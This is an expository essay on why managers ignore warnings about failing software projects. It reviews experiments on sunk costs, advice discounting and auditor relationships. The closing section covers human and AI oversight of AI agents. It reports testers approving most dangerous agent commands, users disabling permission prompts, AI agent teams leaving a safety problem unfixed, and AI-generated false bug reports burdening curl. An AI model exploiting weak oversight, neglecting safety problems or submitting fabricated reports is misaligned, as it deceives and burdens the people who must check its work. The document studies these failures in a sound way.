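A manager may dismiss a warning from someone they believe is competent because they have already spent a lot on the project, are close to finishing it, originally approved it, or overestimate their control over it. Other people may also be giving the manager better news. Psychologists have studied most of these causes using aircraft projects, research budgets and lotteries, so only a few have been tested with warnings about software.

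### Money already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover, so it is not a good reason for a manager to continue a project. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when another firm began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last of the research funds on finishing the plane. When other students read that the company had invested nothing so far and an employee had suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed.

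When Arkes and Blumer repeated the experiment, they asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested put it at 41% on average, and the others at 34%. A manager who has spent heavily may therefore find a warning harder to believe, whoever delivers it. However, the students may have raised their estimates to justify a decision they had already made.

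Arkes and Blumer also found the effect with real money. They gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

One explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that the pain of a loss, or the pleasure of a gain, is the square root of the amount in millions of dollars. A manager who has spent $9 million can stop, or spend another $1 million for an 8% chance of getting all $10 million back:

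stop: −√9 = −3.00

continue: 0.92 × −√10 + 0.08 × 0 = −2.91

Continuing loses another $0.2 million on average, but it feels slightly better than stopping. A manager who had spent nothing would turn down the same bet, because it scores 0.92 × −√1 + 0.08 × √9 = −0.68, while doing nothing scores 0.

Arkes and Blumer thought people also want to avoid looking wasteful. In another of their stories, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a much better press for $10,000. When the company had bought trucks, 77% of students accepted the offer, but only 53% did when it had bought a press. Cancelling a software project means openly admitting waste, and continuing at least postpones that admission.

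Knowing about sunk costs did not seem to help. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, where the more expensive one would be less fun. About a third chose the expensive trip, even among students whose economics course had recently covered sunk costs.

### Nearness to completion

Published experiments broadly agree that sunk costs increase commitment to a project, according to *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*. But in several of these experiments, including the one about the plane, people who had spent more were also closer to finishing. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied the amount spent and the closeness to completion separately.

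In one of their experiments, 226 business students read about a project whose competitor had a better product. They rated how likely they were to approve the next $1 million. The third column below is a calculation that the students did not see, and it assumes that the rest of the work costs as much as the work so far:

| Spent so far | Project complete | Implied cost to finish | Average likelihood of approving $1 million |
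|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | $9 million | 40% |
| $9 million | 10% | $81 million | 39% |
| $1 million | 90% | $0.1 million | 59% |
| $9 million | 90% | $1 million | 58% |

Being nearly finished raised the likelihood of continuing by about 19 percentage points, while the amount already spent made almost no difference. The students were about as willing to continue with $81 million left to spend as with $9 million, so they don't seem to have been working out the remaining cost, even though a lower remaining cost can be a good reason to continue. Conlon and Garland suggest that finishing the project replaces making money as the goal.

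In their other experiment, some of the 582 students learned that a competitor's product was better than theirs, and others that it was worse. The bad news lowered the average likelihood of approving the next $1 million from 77% to 54%. This 23-point drop was larger than the 13-point difference between projects that were 10% and 90% complete.

Conlon and Garland found no sign that bad news had less effect on students whose projects were nearly complete. These students were more willing to continue to begin with, so the same bad news was less likely to stop them. They also saw the competitor as less of a threat, but this difference was significant in only one of the two experiments.

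*Too Close to Quit* (1998) reports the same completion effect among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students, and again finds no typical sunk cost effect. For projects, the evidence for a completion effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sunk cost effect, although the theatre experiment suggests that money already spent can matter by itself.

The completion figure on a software project is usually an estimate, and the messenger may dispute it. If a team reports unfinished work as complete, the project looks closer to the end than it is. This could make the manager more willing to continue, even if the messenger is right that most of the work remains.

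### Responsibility for the original decision

People who approved a project may want to show that they were right. Staw studied this kind of personal responsibility in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974 working paper, published as a journal article in 1976). Some business students chose which of two company divisions would receive research money, while others read that someone else had chosen. They then learned how the division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

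Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate the experiment, lists the 2021 attempt as failed and a 2022 attempt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

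Other experiments are no more consistent. In Arkes and Blumer's plane story, 85% of students would finish the plane when they were the company's president, compared with 64% when it was somebody else's company. But whether students had paid for the ski trips themselves made no significant difference to which trip they chose. Conlon and Garland told some students that they had made the first investment and others that they were newly hired consultants, and this made no difference either. The researchers thought the story was probably too artificial for either group to feel much responsibility.

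In two of their experiments, Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for the original decision evaluated information in a way that favoured reinvesting. This bias partly explained why they reinvested more. Their behaviour resembles that of a manager who overrules a warning, because they had the information but judged it too favourably to the project.

In a working organisation, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan also found conditional support for the idea that escalation falls when the person who made the first decision does not make the later ones.

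A manager may also continue a project to keep other people's trust. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three experiments with 3,888 participants that people placed more trust in decision makers who escalated their commitment, and that these decision makers were in fact more trustworthy. A manager who drops a project at the first warning may look unreliable to the staff and partners who joined it, even if dropping it is the right decision.

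### Illusion of control and office politics

Someone with an illusion of control overestimates their influence over an outcome. The psychologist Ellen Langer's best-known demonstration, from 1975, involved office workers with $1 lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96, even though picking a ticket does not improve its chance of winning.

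Newer evidence casts doubt on that explanation. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) describes 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances. In the exceptions, some participants already believed that identical options were different. Managers may still overestimate their control for other reasons, such as having rescued earlier projects.

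A manager does have some control, unlike the owner of a lottery ticket. CMS, for example, badly underestimated HealthCare.gov's problems but fixed the site after the launch.

In his 2009 dissertation, Cuellar found that the deaf effect was more common when decision makers had an illusion of control and when they saw their environment as highly politicised. The abstract does not show whether each finding came from his experiments or his case study. The finding about politics probably came from the case study, because Cuellar's 2007 plan was to study the organisational environment there. The plan does not mention illusion of control, so that finding could have come from either. Nuijten later tested perceived control in experiments in Rotterdam.

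For the case study, Cuellar proposed interviewing people on US-VISIT, a US government project to track visitors entering and leaving the country. Such interviews can show how politics influenced decisions on one project, but there is no similar project without the politics to compare it with.

Politics could lead a manager to ignore a warning even when the messenger is plainly competent. The manager may suspect that a rival department is using an auditor's findings to take over the project's budget. The findings can be true even if that suspicion is correct.

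### Avoided information, discounted advice and disliked messengers

Three findings from psychology may explain why managers stop taking an auditor's calls, or hear a warning but change their plans too little. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviewed evidence that people avoid information that could upset them, even when it is free and useful. They can do this by not looking, not paying attention or interpreting what they see in a biased way. For example, *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) found that investors logged in to their accounts 9.5% less after the market fell.

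That drop is modest, and an investor who plans to hold shares for decades may lose nothing by not checking them, but a manager who avoids an auditor loses the chance to fix the project. The IT director in case 1 of the Dutch interviews may have been avoiding bad news when he stopped answering the auditor's calls, though he was also busy with emergencies.

People who do listen tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured this in three studies. In this kind of study, people estimate something such as the date of a historical event, see another person's estimate and then give a final answer. The weight they put on the advice is:

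weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Experiments on advice-taking measure how much weight people give to advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. The average is typically around 0.3. Suppose a manager expects a system to be three months late and an auditor expects twelve. With a weight of 0.3, the manager's new estimate is 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.7 months. If the manager would change course only for a delay of more than six months, the project continues as planned. If the manager gave both estimates equal weight, the new estimate would be 7.5 months and the manager would change course.

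Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. An auditor might therefore reduce the discounting by explaining the finding. But a manager who knows more about the project than the auditor is right to give their own estimate more weight.

People also come to dislike whoever brings bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. In the first, participants learned the result of a random draw from someone who had no influence over it, and they liked that person less if the result was bad. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected and weaker when participants knew the messenger meant well.

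This might explain why the manager in case 7 questioned the auditors' competence only after they raised concerns. However, the experiments were mainly about liking, and a manager can dislike an auditor without thinking the auditor incompetent.

### Contradictory reports

Executives can also reject a true warning because other people tell them the project is fine. In Case #418, external auditors reviewing a system's design thought the project management was so "shoddy" that they reported it to the controller and senior executives. But three insiders, including the project manager, were giving the executives a different account.

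Suppose that the warning came from the careful auditor in the earlier example, who flags 24 troubled projects and 14 sound ones. The odds of trouble are then 24 to 14, or 1.71, which is a 63% chance. The optimistic project manager from the same example says that all is well on 70% of troubled projects and 95% of sound ones, so this reassurance changes the odds only slightly:

1.71 × (0.70 / 0.95) = 1.26, or a 56% chance of trouble

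If three equally optimistic people each reached that view independently, the odds would fall further:

1.71 × (0.70 / 0.95)³ = 0.69, or a 41% chance of trouble

In the earlier example, pausing a project was worthwhile only when the chance of trouble exceeded 50%. The executives should therefore pause after one reassurance but not after three independent ones. If all three people are repeating the project manager's status report, their reassurances should count as one. Executives who count them as three could wrongly let the project continue even if they aren't biased in its favour. Even if the chance of trouble were 41%, a cheap review would be worthwhile.

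### Which causes have researchers tested on software projects?

Several of these explanations come from settings quite unlike a warning about software:

| Cause | Where the main evidence comes from | Evidence on the deaf effect in software projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Aircraft project, theatre tickets | Carried over |
| Nearness to completion | Research and development projects | Carried over |
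| Personal responsibility | Research budgets | Carried over |
| Illusion of control | Lotteries and other games of chance | Cuellar's dissertation |
| Politicised environment | Information systems projects | Cuellar's dissertation, probably the case study |
| Information avoidance | Investment accounts | Carried over, with suggestive interviews |
| Advice discounting | Estimation tasks | Carried over |
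| Dislike of messengers | Random draws | Carried over, with suggestive interviews |
| Contradictory reports | Interviews with auditors | Auditors' accounts, including Case #418 |

Researchers have also compared sunk cost and completion in a role-playing experiment about an IT project. But the business students in it were reacting to the project's uncertain prospects, not to a colleague's warning that it was failing. Experiments that include such a warning have mostly varied the messenger, as Lee and colleagues did with the bank's new system.

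### Motivated dismissal or honest disagreement?

Managers can dismiss a true warning even when they are not trying to protect themselves. In the earlier example, the careful auditor's warning raised the estimated chance of trouble from 30% to 63%, but only from 5% to 17% where trouble was rare. Two managers who start from those different estimates can both weigh the warning correctly, yet only the one who started at 30% should pause the project.

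A manager who continues a project despite an auditor's warning may honestly disagree with it, or may be influenced by a personal stake in the project. To find out which is more likely, a company could show the auditor's report and the manager's reply to experienced managers with no stake in the project. If most of them would also continue, honest disagreement is the more likely explanation. If nearly all would stop, the manager's stake probably affected the decision. The reply matters because the manager may know something that the auditor missed.

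The company could also ask the manager, before the audit, what result would justify a delay. Suppose the manager agrees to postpone a payment system if it loses more than one transaction in 10,000. It loses five in the test, and the manager now says the test was unrealistic. The objection could be right, but it would be more convincing if the manager had raised it before seeing the result. Knowing whether the manager had accepted good results from the same test would also help.

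A manager's response to the offer of a quick independent check may be the most revealing. A manager who believes the project is sound should expect the check to confirm it, so refusing one that costs little and delays nothing suggests that the manager does not want to know. Asking for more evidence is harder to interpret. To show that it was not just stalling, the steering committee in case 6 could have agreed in advance what it would do if the new data confirmed the auditor's concerns.

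## What makes managers more likely to listen?

In role-playing experiments, people are more likely to redirect a troubled project when the warning comes from an auditor whom the story presents as a trusted partner. They also seem slightly more likely to redirect it when told that their colleagues would. Saying that top management strongly supported the auditor made no difference overall. Most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers who used the same story about a pensions system.

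### The pensions project

The participant plays a senior vice president at a large insurance company who has inherited a project called PENSION-VIEW. The system would let the public look up all their pension information in one place. The company expects to gain €60 million if it is first to offer a reliable service, but nothing if the system is late or unreliable in its first month.

The main risk is that the system has to collect data from many other systems. Shortly before the launch, Mr Johnson, the internal auditor from the Belgian experiment, reports serious weaknesses in how the team has tested these connections and advises redirecting the project. Participants then rate how willing they are to continue as planned.

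The researchers use this rating as a stand-in for the deaf effect. But the deaf effect requires a failing project, and participants never learn whether PENSION-VIEW is failing. Continuing could be sensible even if the launch will probably go wrong. Suppose a participant thinks the system has a 40% chance of working reliably if the launch goes ahead, and a 30% chance of being both reliable and first if the team stops to improve its testing. Continuing then gains €24 million on average, and redirecting gains €18 million.

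Comparing the versions is still fair because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. A lower score means that participants followed the auditor's advice more closely, but not necessarily that they made a better decision. Unlike many real managers, participants had no original decision of their own to defend, because they inherited the project.

### Does the auditor want to help?

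In experiments for his 2012 doctoral thesis in Rotterdam, Nuijten tested three possible influences on project owners: their relationship with the auditor, how much control they felt they had, and whether the message was about gains or losses.

The two kinds of relationship come from two theories about how to govern an organisation. Agency theory assumes that managers have their own goals and may withhold information, so someone needs to monitor them and expose their failures. Stewardship theory assumes that managers share the organisation's goals, so an auditor can help by challenging and improving their decisions. *Internal Audit Effectiveness* (Verbraak-Kolevska, 2018) explains that an auditor who follows agency theory acts as an opponent to managers, while one who follows stewardship theory acts as a partner.

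*Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments on how people respond to a warning from an auditor they see as a partner or as an opponent. Participants who saw the auditor as a partner found the warning more relevant and the project riskier, and were less willing to continue the project.

The result on relevance supports Cuellar's model, unlike the later Belgian experiment, but both studies found that the relationship itself made a difference.

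### Gains, losses and control

Nuijten and colleagues found that the relationship mattered less when the story described the outcomes of redirecting or continuing as losses. Prospect theory offers a possible reason. Suppose that redirecting would certainly gain €20 million, while continuing would give a one-in-three chance of gaining €60 million. With the same square-root rule as in the sunk cost example, redirecting feels better:

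redirect: √20 = 4.47

continue: 1/3 × √60 = 2.58

Now suppose that the manager already thinks of the €60 million as the company's money. Redirecting means a certain loss of €40 million, and continuing means a two-in-three chance of losing all €60 million:

redirect: −√40 = −6.32

continue: 2/3 × −√60 = −5.16

Thinking in terms of losses makes continuing a project feel better, even though the choice is the same. A manager who thinks this way may therefore lean toward continuing no matter who gives the warning, so a good relationship with that person may help less.

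An auditor could try to avoid this by describing what redirecting would save. However, the published finding is that framing changes the effect of the relationship. It doesn't show that talking about gains alone makes managers listen. A manager who has already promised the board the €60 million may also see anything less as a loss, however the auditor words the report.

The relationship mattered more when participants felt they had a lot of control over the project. Confident managers may assume they can handle a problem raised by an opponent, but take the same problem seriously when it comes from someone on their side. If so, partnership would help most with the managers who are otherwise least likely to listen, since Cuellar found that an illusion of control made the deaf effect more common.

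### Support from top management

Verbraak-Kolevska had worked in auditing for almost 25 years and began the research while working at a large Dutch bank. The chief executive there read almost every audit report and took a personal interest in resolving serious problems, which raised the question of how much such support helps auditors. Earlier research suggested it helps a lot. For example, a study of Israeli organisations found that the effectiveness of internal auditors depended mainly on support from top management.

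The Belgian experiment in *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, a chapter of the thesis, tested this with 93 accounting students, but 15 of their forms were unusable. In some versions, the company's executive board paid great attention to audit recommendations and personally followed up on them, while in others the board ignored them.

Students were much less willing to continue when Mr Johnson was a partner than when he was an opponent. The coefficient from partnership to willingness to continue was −0.414. Because roughly half the students read about a partner, this equals a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between the two groups. About 80% of the students with a partner would be less willing to continue than the average student with an opponent.

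The coefficient for top management support was −0.003, or practically nothing. But this average hid opposite results for partners and opponents. The full model included an interaction, which is a term that lets the effect of one variable depend on another:

willingness to continue = −0.424 × partner + 0.010 × support + 0.207 × partner × support + everything else

Suppose that a partner and strong support each count as +1, while an opponent and weak support each count as −1. These values are approximately right when the groups are nearly equal in size and the researcher measures everything in standard deviations. The effect of support is then:

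with a partner: 0.010 + 0.207 = 0.217

with an opponent: 0.010 − 0.207 = −0.197

Strong support therefore made students more willing to listen to an opponent, and apparently less willing to listen to a partner. The relationship mattered more when support was weak (a coefficient of about −0.63) than when it was strong (about −0.22).

One sentence in the chapter wrongly states that the relationship matters more under strong support, but the chapter's table, graph and main findings all agree with the calculation here. A recommendation in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the thesis, also wrongly suggests that support helps partners more than opponents.

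Support from the board might hurt a partner by making a helpful colleague look like an enforcer. The students' ratings fit this idea, but only weakly. They rated how far they saw Mr Johnson as a trusted partner on a seven-point scale. The average for the partner fell from 5.68 with weak support to 5.18 with strong support, while the average for the opponent rose from 3.74 to 4.02. This difference in direction was not statistically significant.

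Verbraak-Kolevska suggests that describing close follow-up by the board may also draw attention to the trouble managers will face if they ignore the auditor. Students might then think in terms of losses and take more risks.

The harm to partners may also be a chance result. Only about 20 students read each version of the story, and the interaction barely reached statistical significance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that neither the benefit to opponents nor the harm to partners would be significant on its own. The pattern is worth testing again, but this evidence is too weak to justify a well-liked auditor turning down the board's support.

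It also gives little evidence of what support can do at work. The board in the story could not call the students the following week to ask why they had ignored the audit, and it could not stop the project itself. In the Dutch interviews, most projects stopped or changed course after auditors took their concerns to someone more senior. A powerful ally may be useful mainly when the manager still refuses to listen.

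### What other managers do

A nudge slightly changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. One common nudge is a descriptive norm, which tells people what most others do in the same situation. In one experiment, hotel guests reused their towels more when a card told them most guests did so. The card worked best when it referred to guests who had stayed in the same room.

Two experiments published in 2024 added a descriptive norm to the PENSION-VIEW story. In half the versions, Mr Johnson also told participants that most project owners in the company redirect their projects in these circumstances, and urged them to do the same. The stories again presented him as either a partner or an opponent. One experiment used 88 American managers with an average of 18 years' work experience, including about seven with information systems projects. The other used 170 students at two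 Belgian universities.

Participants rated how far they thought that their colleagues would redirect the project. The researchers expected Mr Johnson's message to strengthen this belief, and the belief to reduce willingness to continue. They found both effects in both experiments:

| Path | Managers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| From the message to the belief that colleagues would redirect | 0.281 | 0.219 |
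| From that belief to willingness to continue | −0.243 | −0.194 |
| From partnership to the belief that colleagues would redirect | 0.277 | 0.297 |
| From partnership directly to willingness to continue | −0.242 | −0.304 |

Multiplying the coefficients along the path gives the indirect effect of the message:

managers: 0.281 × −0.243 = −0.07

students: 0.219 × −0.194 = −0.04

These effects are statistically significant but small. For the managers, −0.07 is equivalent to a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations between those who received the message and those who did not. About 56% of the managers with the message would be less willing to continue than the average manager without it, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

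Partnership had a larger effect because it also worked directly. Its total effect (direct plus indirect) was −0.31 for the managers and −0.36 for the students.

Even the small effect of the message is uncertain, because it depends on how participants rated their colleagues. The questionnaire asked whether most project owners in the company redirect the project under these circumstances, which is almost exactly what Mr Johnson had just told half the participants. Their agreement therefore partly measures whether they had read and believed him. This belief also may not have influenced their decision. People often assume that others would choose as they do, so participants who had decided to redirect may have concluded that their colleagues would too.

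### Did the message work only for partners?

*Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*, another chapter of the 2018 thesis, contains a different analysis of a student experiment with this message. The message reduced willingness to continue when it came from a partner (coefficient −0.326) but had no significant effect when it came from an opponent (0.094). This makes sense, because a manager who distrusts Mr Johnson has little reason to believe what he says about other project owners.

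These students are probably the same ones as in the 2024 student experiment. The thesis describes 171 undergraduates and the later publication 170, but both groups attended accounting and information systems courses at two Belgian universities, had 1.5 years of work experience on average, and were 63% male and 75% European. So the managers seem to be the only independent group on which the message has been tested since. The 2024 analysis treated the message and the relationship as separate influences, so it does not show whether the message works for opponents.

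The thesis result also depends on which students the analysis included. Of the 171 students, 147 gave usable answers, but 44 of those failed a question about whether Mr Johnson had mentioned their colleagues. The analysis excluded them, leaving 103. Students who forgot the message were probably the ones it influenced least. Leaving them out could make the message look more effective than it was, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

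The chapter also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. The *p*-values were 0.036 for the overall effect of the message and 0.042 for its interaction with partnership. The more common two-tailed tests would give about 0.07 and 0.08, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Can auditors use this message at work?

The 2024 research also included interviews with ten chief audit executives in the Netherlands and Belgium. Eight had at least occasionally told managers what their colleagues do. Nine thought this could work, and all ten said it depends on the organisation's culture. One compared competitive managers to cyclists in the Tour de France, who may ride harder when they learn that a rival is giving up. Two others worked in organisations where projects were generally run so badly that managers would see no reason to copy their colleagues.

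The executive who disagreed thought information systems projects fail so often that companies should accept the failures. This executive also objected to auditors pushing managers toward a particular solution, because finding solutions is the managers' responsibility.

The interviewees saw no serious ethical problem with the message as long as it was true. But it may be untrue in the companies where auditors most need it, since most project owners in a company with a strong deaf effect presumably continue after a warning. An honest auditor there could not say that most redirect, and saying that most continue might make things worse. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* gives the example of a sign at a national park in Arizona, which told visitors that many people had taken petrified wood. Theft increased, apparently because visitors concluded that it was normal.

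The ten executives came from a researcher's professional network and were judging their own methods. They may remember the managers who agreed with them better than those who did not, and the interviews did not include the managers.

### When to deliver the warning

Verbraak-Kolevska also asked when auditors should deliver a warning. *The influence of ‘Timing’ on the effectiveness of the Internal Audit function* describes focus groups with internal auditors and the managers they audit. Some of the timing factors participants raised are part of ordinary work, such as the manager's schedule and the steps of an audit. Others come from regulators' requests, which auditors cannot postpone, or from unusual events such as incidents and major projects.

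In a follow-up study, *Views on the Influence of ‘Timing’ on the Effectiveness*, auditors and managers ranked these factors by importance. Verbraak-Kolevska then looked for groups of people with similar rankings and found five points of view:

- Auditors should report important problems immediately, even before they have all the evidence.
- They should build a good relationship with the manager first.
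- They should report problems during a project, while it is still possible to fix them cheaply.
- They should wait until they have enough evidence.
- They should report immediately and decide on the timing independently, whatever other people prefer.

Both auditors and managers held each of these views. The thesis concludes that there is no set rule for choosing the right moment, although all five groups valued early warnings.

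*Conclusions* also presents the influence of timing on auditors' effectiveness as a finding. The studies do not establish this, because they collected opinions about timing and did not compare how managers responded to early and late warnings. Researchers could test it fairly simply by giving participants the same warning about PENSION-VIEW either six months or two weeks before launch and comparing how many in each group redirect the project.

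Some indirect evidence supports warning early. People are more willing to continue a project that is nearly finished, so an auditor who waits for complete evidence may face a manager who is more determined to continue. A reasonable compromise would be to report early and state how certain the finding is. The auditor can then update the report as evidence comes in, and the manager can decide whether to pay for a quick check in the meantime.

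*Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* proposes two other changes that researchers could test. An auditor could deliver a warning just after the manager's performance appraisal, when admitting to a problem may feel less dangerous. A company could also change its project reviews so that a project with a major unresolved risk stops unless the manager justifies continuing. This rule would make warnings harder to ignore, even for a manager who dislikes the auditor, but false alarms would also stop projects until somebody dealt with them.

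### Is it the relationship or the trust?

The most consistent result in these experiments is that participants listened more to an auditor described as a partner than to one described as an opponent, but the relationship may not be the cause. The story describes the auditor, in capital letters, as either a "TRUSTED PARTNER" or an "OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED". Participants may have wanted advice from someone on their side, or they may simply have followed an instruction about whom to believe.

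The researchers' check that participants had noticed the difference has the same problem. They asked how far participants saw the auditor as a trusted partner, how far they saw the auditor as a collaborative partner, and where they would place the auditor between a "non-trusted opponent" and a "trusted partner". Two of these three questions combine trust with partnership, so the answers can't separate the two.

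If the result is about trust, it largely repeats the earlier experiments on credibility, and the participants' behaviour looks more reasonable. An auditor who sets out to embarrass project owners may exaggerate, and a manager who suspects this should give each warning less weight. But an auditor looking for failures may also find more real ones, so the manager still has good reason to ask for the test results.

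The students did not entirely accept the description of the auditor as an opponent. In the experiment on top management support, they gave him an average of 3.86 out of 7 on the trusted-partner scale, close to the midpoint of 4. Perhaps they trusted him somewhat because he had found serious weaknesses in the testing. A real auditor whom managers thoroughly distrust might find it harder to get them to listen than Mr Johnson did in the story.

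Researchers could separate relationship from trust with four descriptions of the auditor:

| | Reports have usually been accurate | Reports have often been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the project owner to succeed** | Helpful and reliable | Helpful but unreliable |
| **Wants to expose the project owner's failures** | Hostile but reliable | Hostile and unreliable |

If participants listen to a reliable auditor about as much when the auditor is hostile as when the auditor is helpful, the relationship matters little once people know that the auditor is usually right. If they prefer the helpful but unreliable auditor to the hostile but reliable one, managers are probably choosing advisers by how pleasant they are, which would be a much more worrying form of deafness than anything the PENSION-VIEW experiments have shown.

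### What partnership may cost

Verbraak-Kolevska recommends that auditors build a partnership with managers, and gives an example from a large Dutch bank. At the end of an audit there, a senior audit manager put the findings on posters around a room instead of presenting them across a table. The managers walked from poster to poster with the auditors and wrote down what they would do about each problem. According to *Conclusions*, the managers showed strong commitment and liked the meeting. The example covers only one meeting, with no comparison group, and doesn't show whether the managers later fixed the problems.

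Being a partner to managers can conflict with an auditor's independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and consulting activity". An auditor who depends on a manager's goodwill may hesitate to report something that would damage it. Verbraak-Kolevska acknowledges some tension between auditors' independence and their emphasis on good relationships.

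The experiments can't measure this drawback because Mr Johnson always delivers the warning. At work, a troubled project gets attention only if the auditor reports the problem *and* the manager acts on the report. Suppose an opponent warns about 80% of troubled projects and managers act on 40% of those warnings. Managers then deal with 32 of every 100 troubled projects. If a partner also warns about 80% and managers act on 60% of those warnings, they deal with 48. But if friendship or close involvement leads the partner to warn about only 50%, they deal with 30, fewer than with the opponent.

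With these invented figures, partnership helps as long as the auditor still reports at least 53% of troubled projects. An auditor would have to start reporting far fewer of them to cancel out the benefit.

If an auditor gave fewer warnings, the absence of a warning would also be less reassuring. Take the earlier example of 100 projects, 30 of them in trouble, with false alarms on 20% of the sound ones. If the auditor flags 80% of the troubled projects, the chance that an unflagged project is in trouble is 10%. If the auditor flags only 50%, the chance is 21%. The board may not notice the change, because it sees a friendly audit department and fewer complaints.

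Listening more also helps only if the warnings are right. A manager who trusts a partner may be too quick to act on a false alarm, and the PENSION-VIEW story doesn't test whether participants can tell a sound warning from a mistaken one.

Verbraak-Kolevska suggests that auditors could switch between the two roles or combine them, depending on how much support they have from top management. But in the Dutch cases, some managers felt betrayed when auditors who had worked closely with a project returned to their formal role. A company could instead give the roles to different people, so that one auditor helps the team manage its risks and another, with no obligation to the project owner, reports on whether the project should continue.

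## Do people and AI systems that supervise AI agents ignore reported problems?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file editor and reports the result. Its overseer is the person or AI system that receives the reports and decides what happens next. Overseers do let serious problems through. In one experiment, professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands an agent seemed to propose, and teams of AI agents often left alone a safety problem that a single agent would have tried to fix. Maintainers of open-source software, however, seem mostly to believe accurate AI-written reports but lack time to deal with them all.

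This evidence is indirect. No published experiment seems to have tested whether overseers discount an agent's honest statement that its task failed, is incomplete or could not be checked. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same failure report and varying what they are told about the agent, much as the bank experiment varied the standing of the person giving the warning.

The best-known research on how people react to a machine's mistakes is a set of experiments on "algorithm aversion" that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even though it forecast better than the humans they could bet on instead. Those models did not report their own errors, but if overseers react the same way to an AI agent that does, they could trust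 an honest agent less than one that hides its mistakes. People who use AI agents every day may react differently from the people in these experiments.

### How closely people check an agent's requests

For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users for permission before running most commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

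Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repetition may have made them less attentive. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

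Anthropic had an interest in showing that people review commands badly, since it was replacing their review with its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. Even so, with a refusal rate of 13.6%, people could be much more careful at work and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

The testers had to recognise dangerous commands without being warned, so of the three forms of deafness, their behaviour is closest to not hearing. It is weak evidence of whether they would have overruled an agent that told them plainly that something was wrong.

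Some users turn off an agent's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue. Turning off the requests is understandable when nearly all of them concern harmless commands. People in the alarm experiments similarly responded less when few alarms were true.

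The same users pay more attention to plans. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the difference suggests that users would pay more attention to a failure report if the agent stopped and asked for a decision than if it mentioned the failure among routine messages.

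### The worthless reports to curl

AI-generated security reports to open-source projects are the closest real-life case of people receiving bad news from AI. The recipients have to decide whether to believe each report and what to do about it. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI is reporting a flaw in someone else's work rather than its own failure, and a person usually sends the report.

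The best-documented project is curl, a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. In *The pressure*, its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that it had perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). In the early years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability.

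That share fell sharply in 2025, when AI made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by early July, only about 5% of the year's reports had proved genuine and about 20% were what he called AI slop. Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team worked 30 to 240 hours for each one it found.

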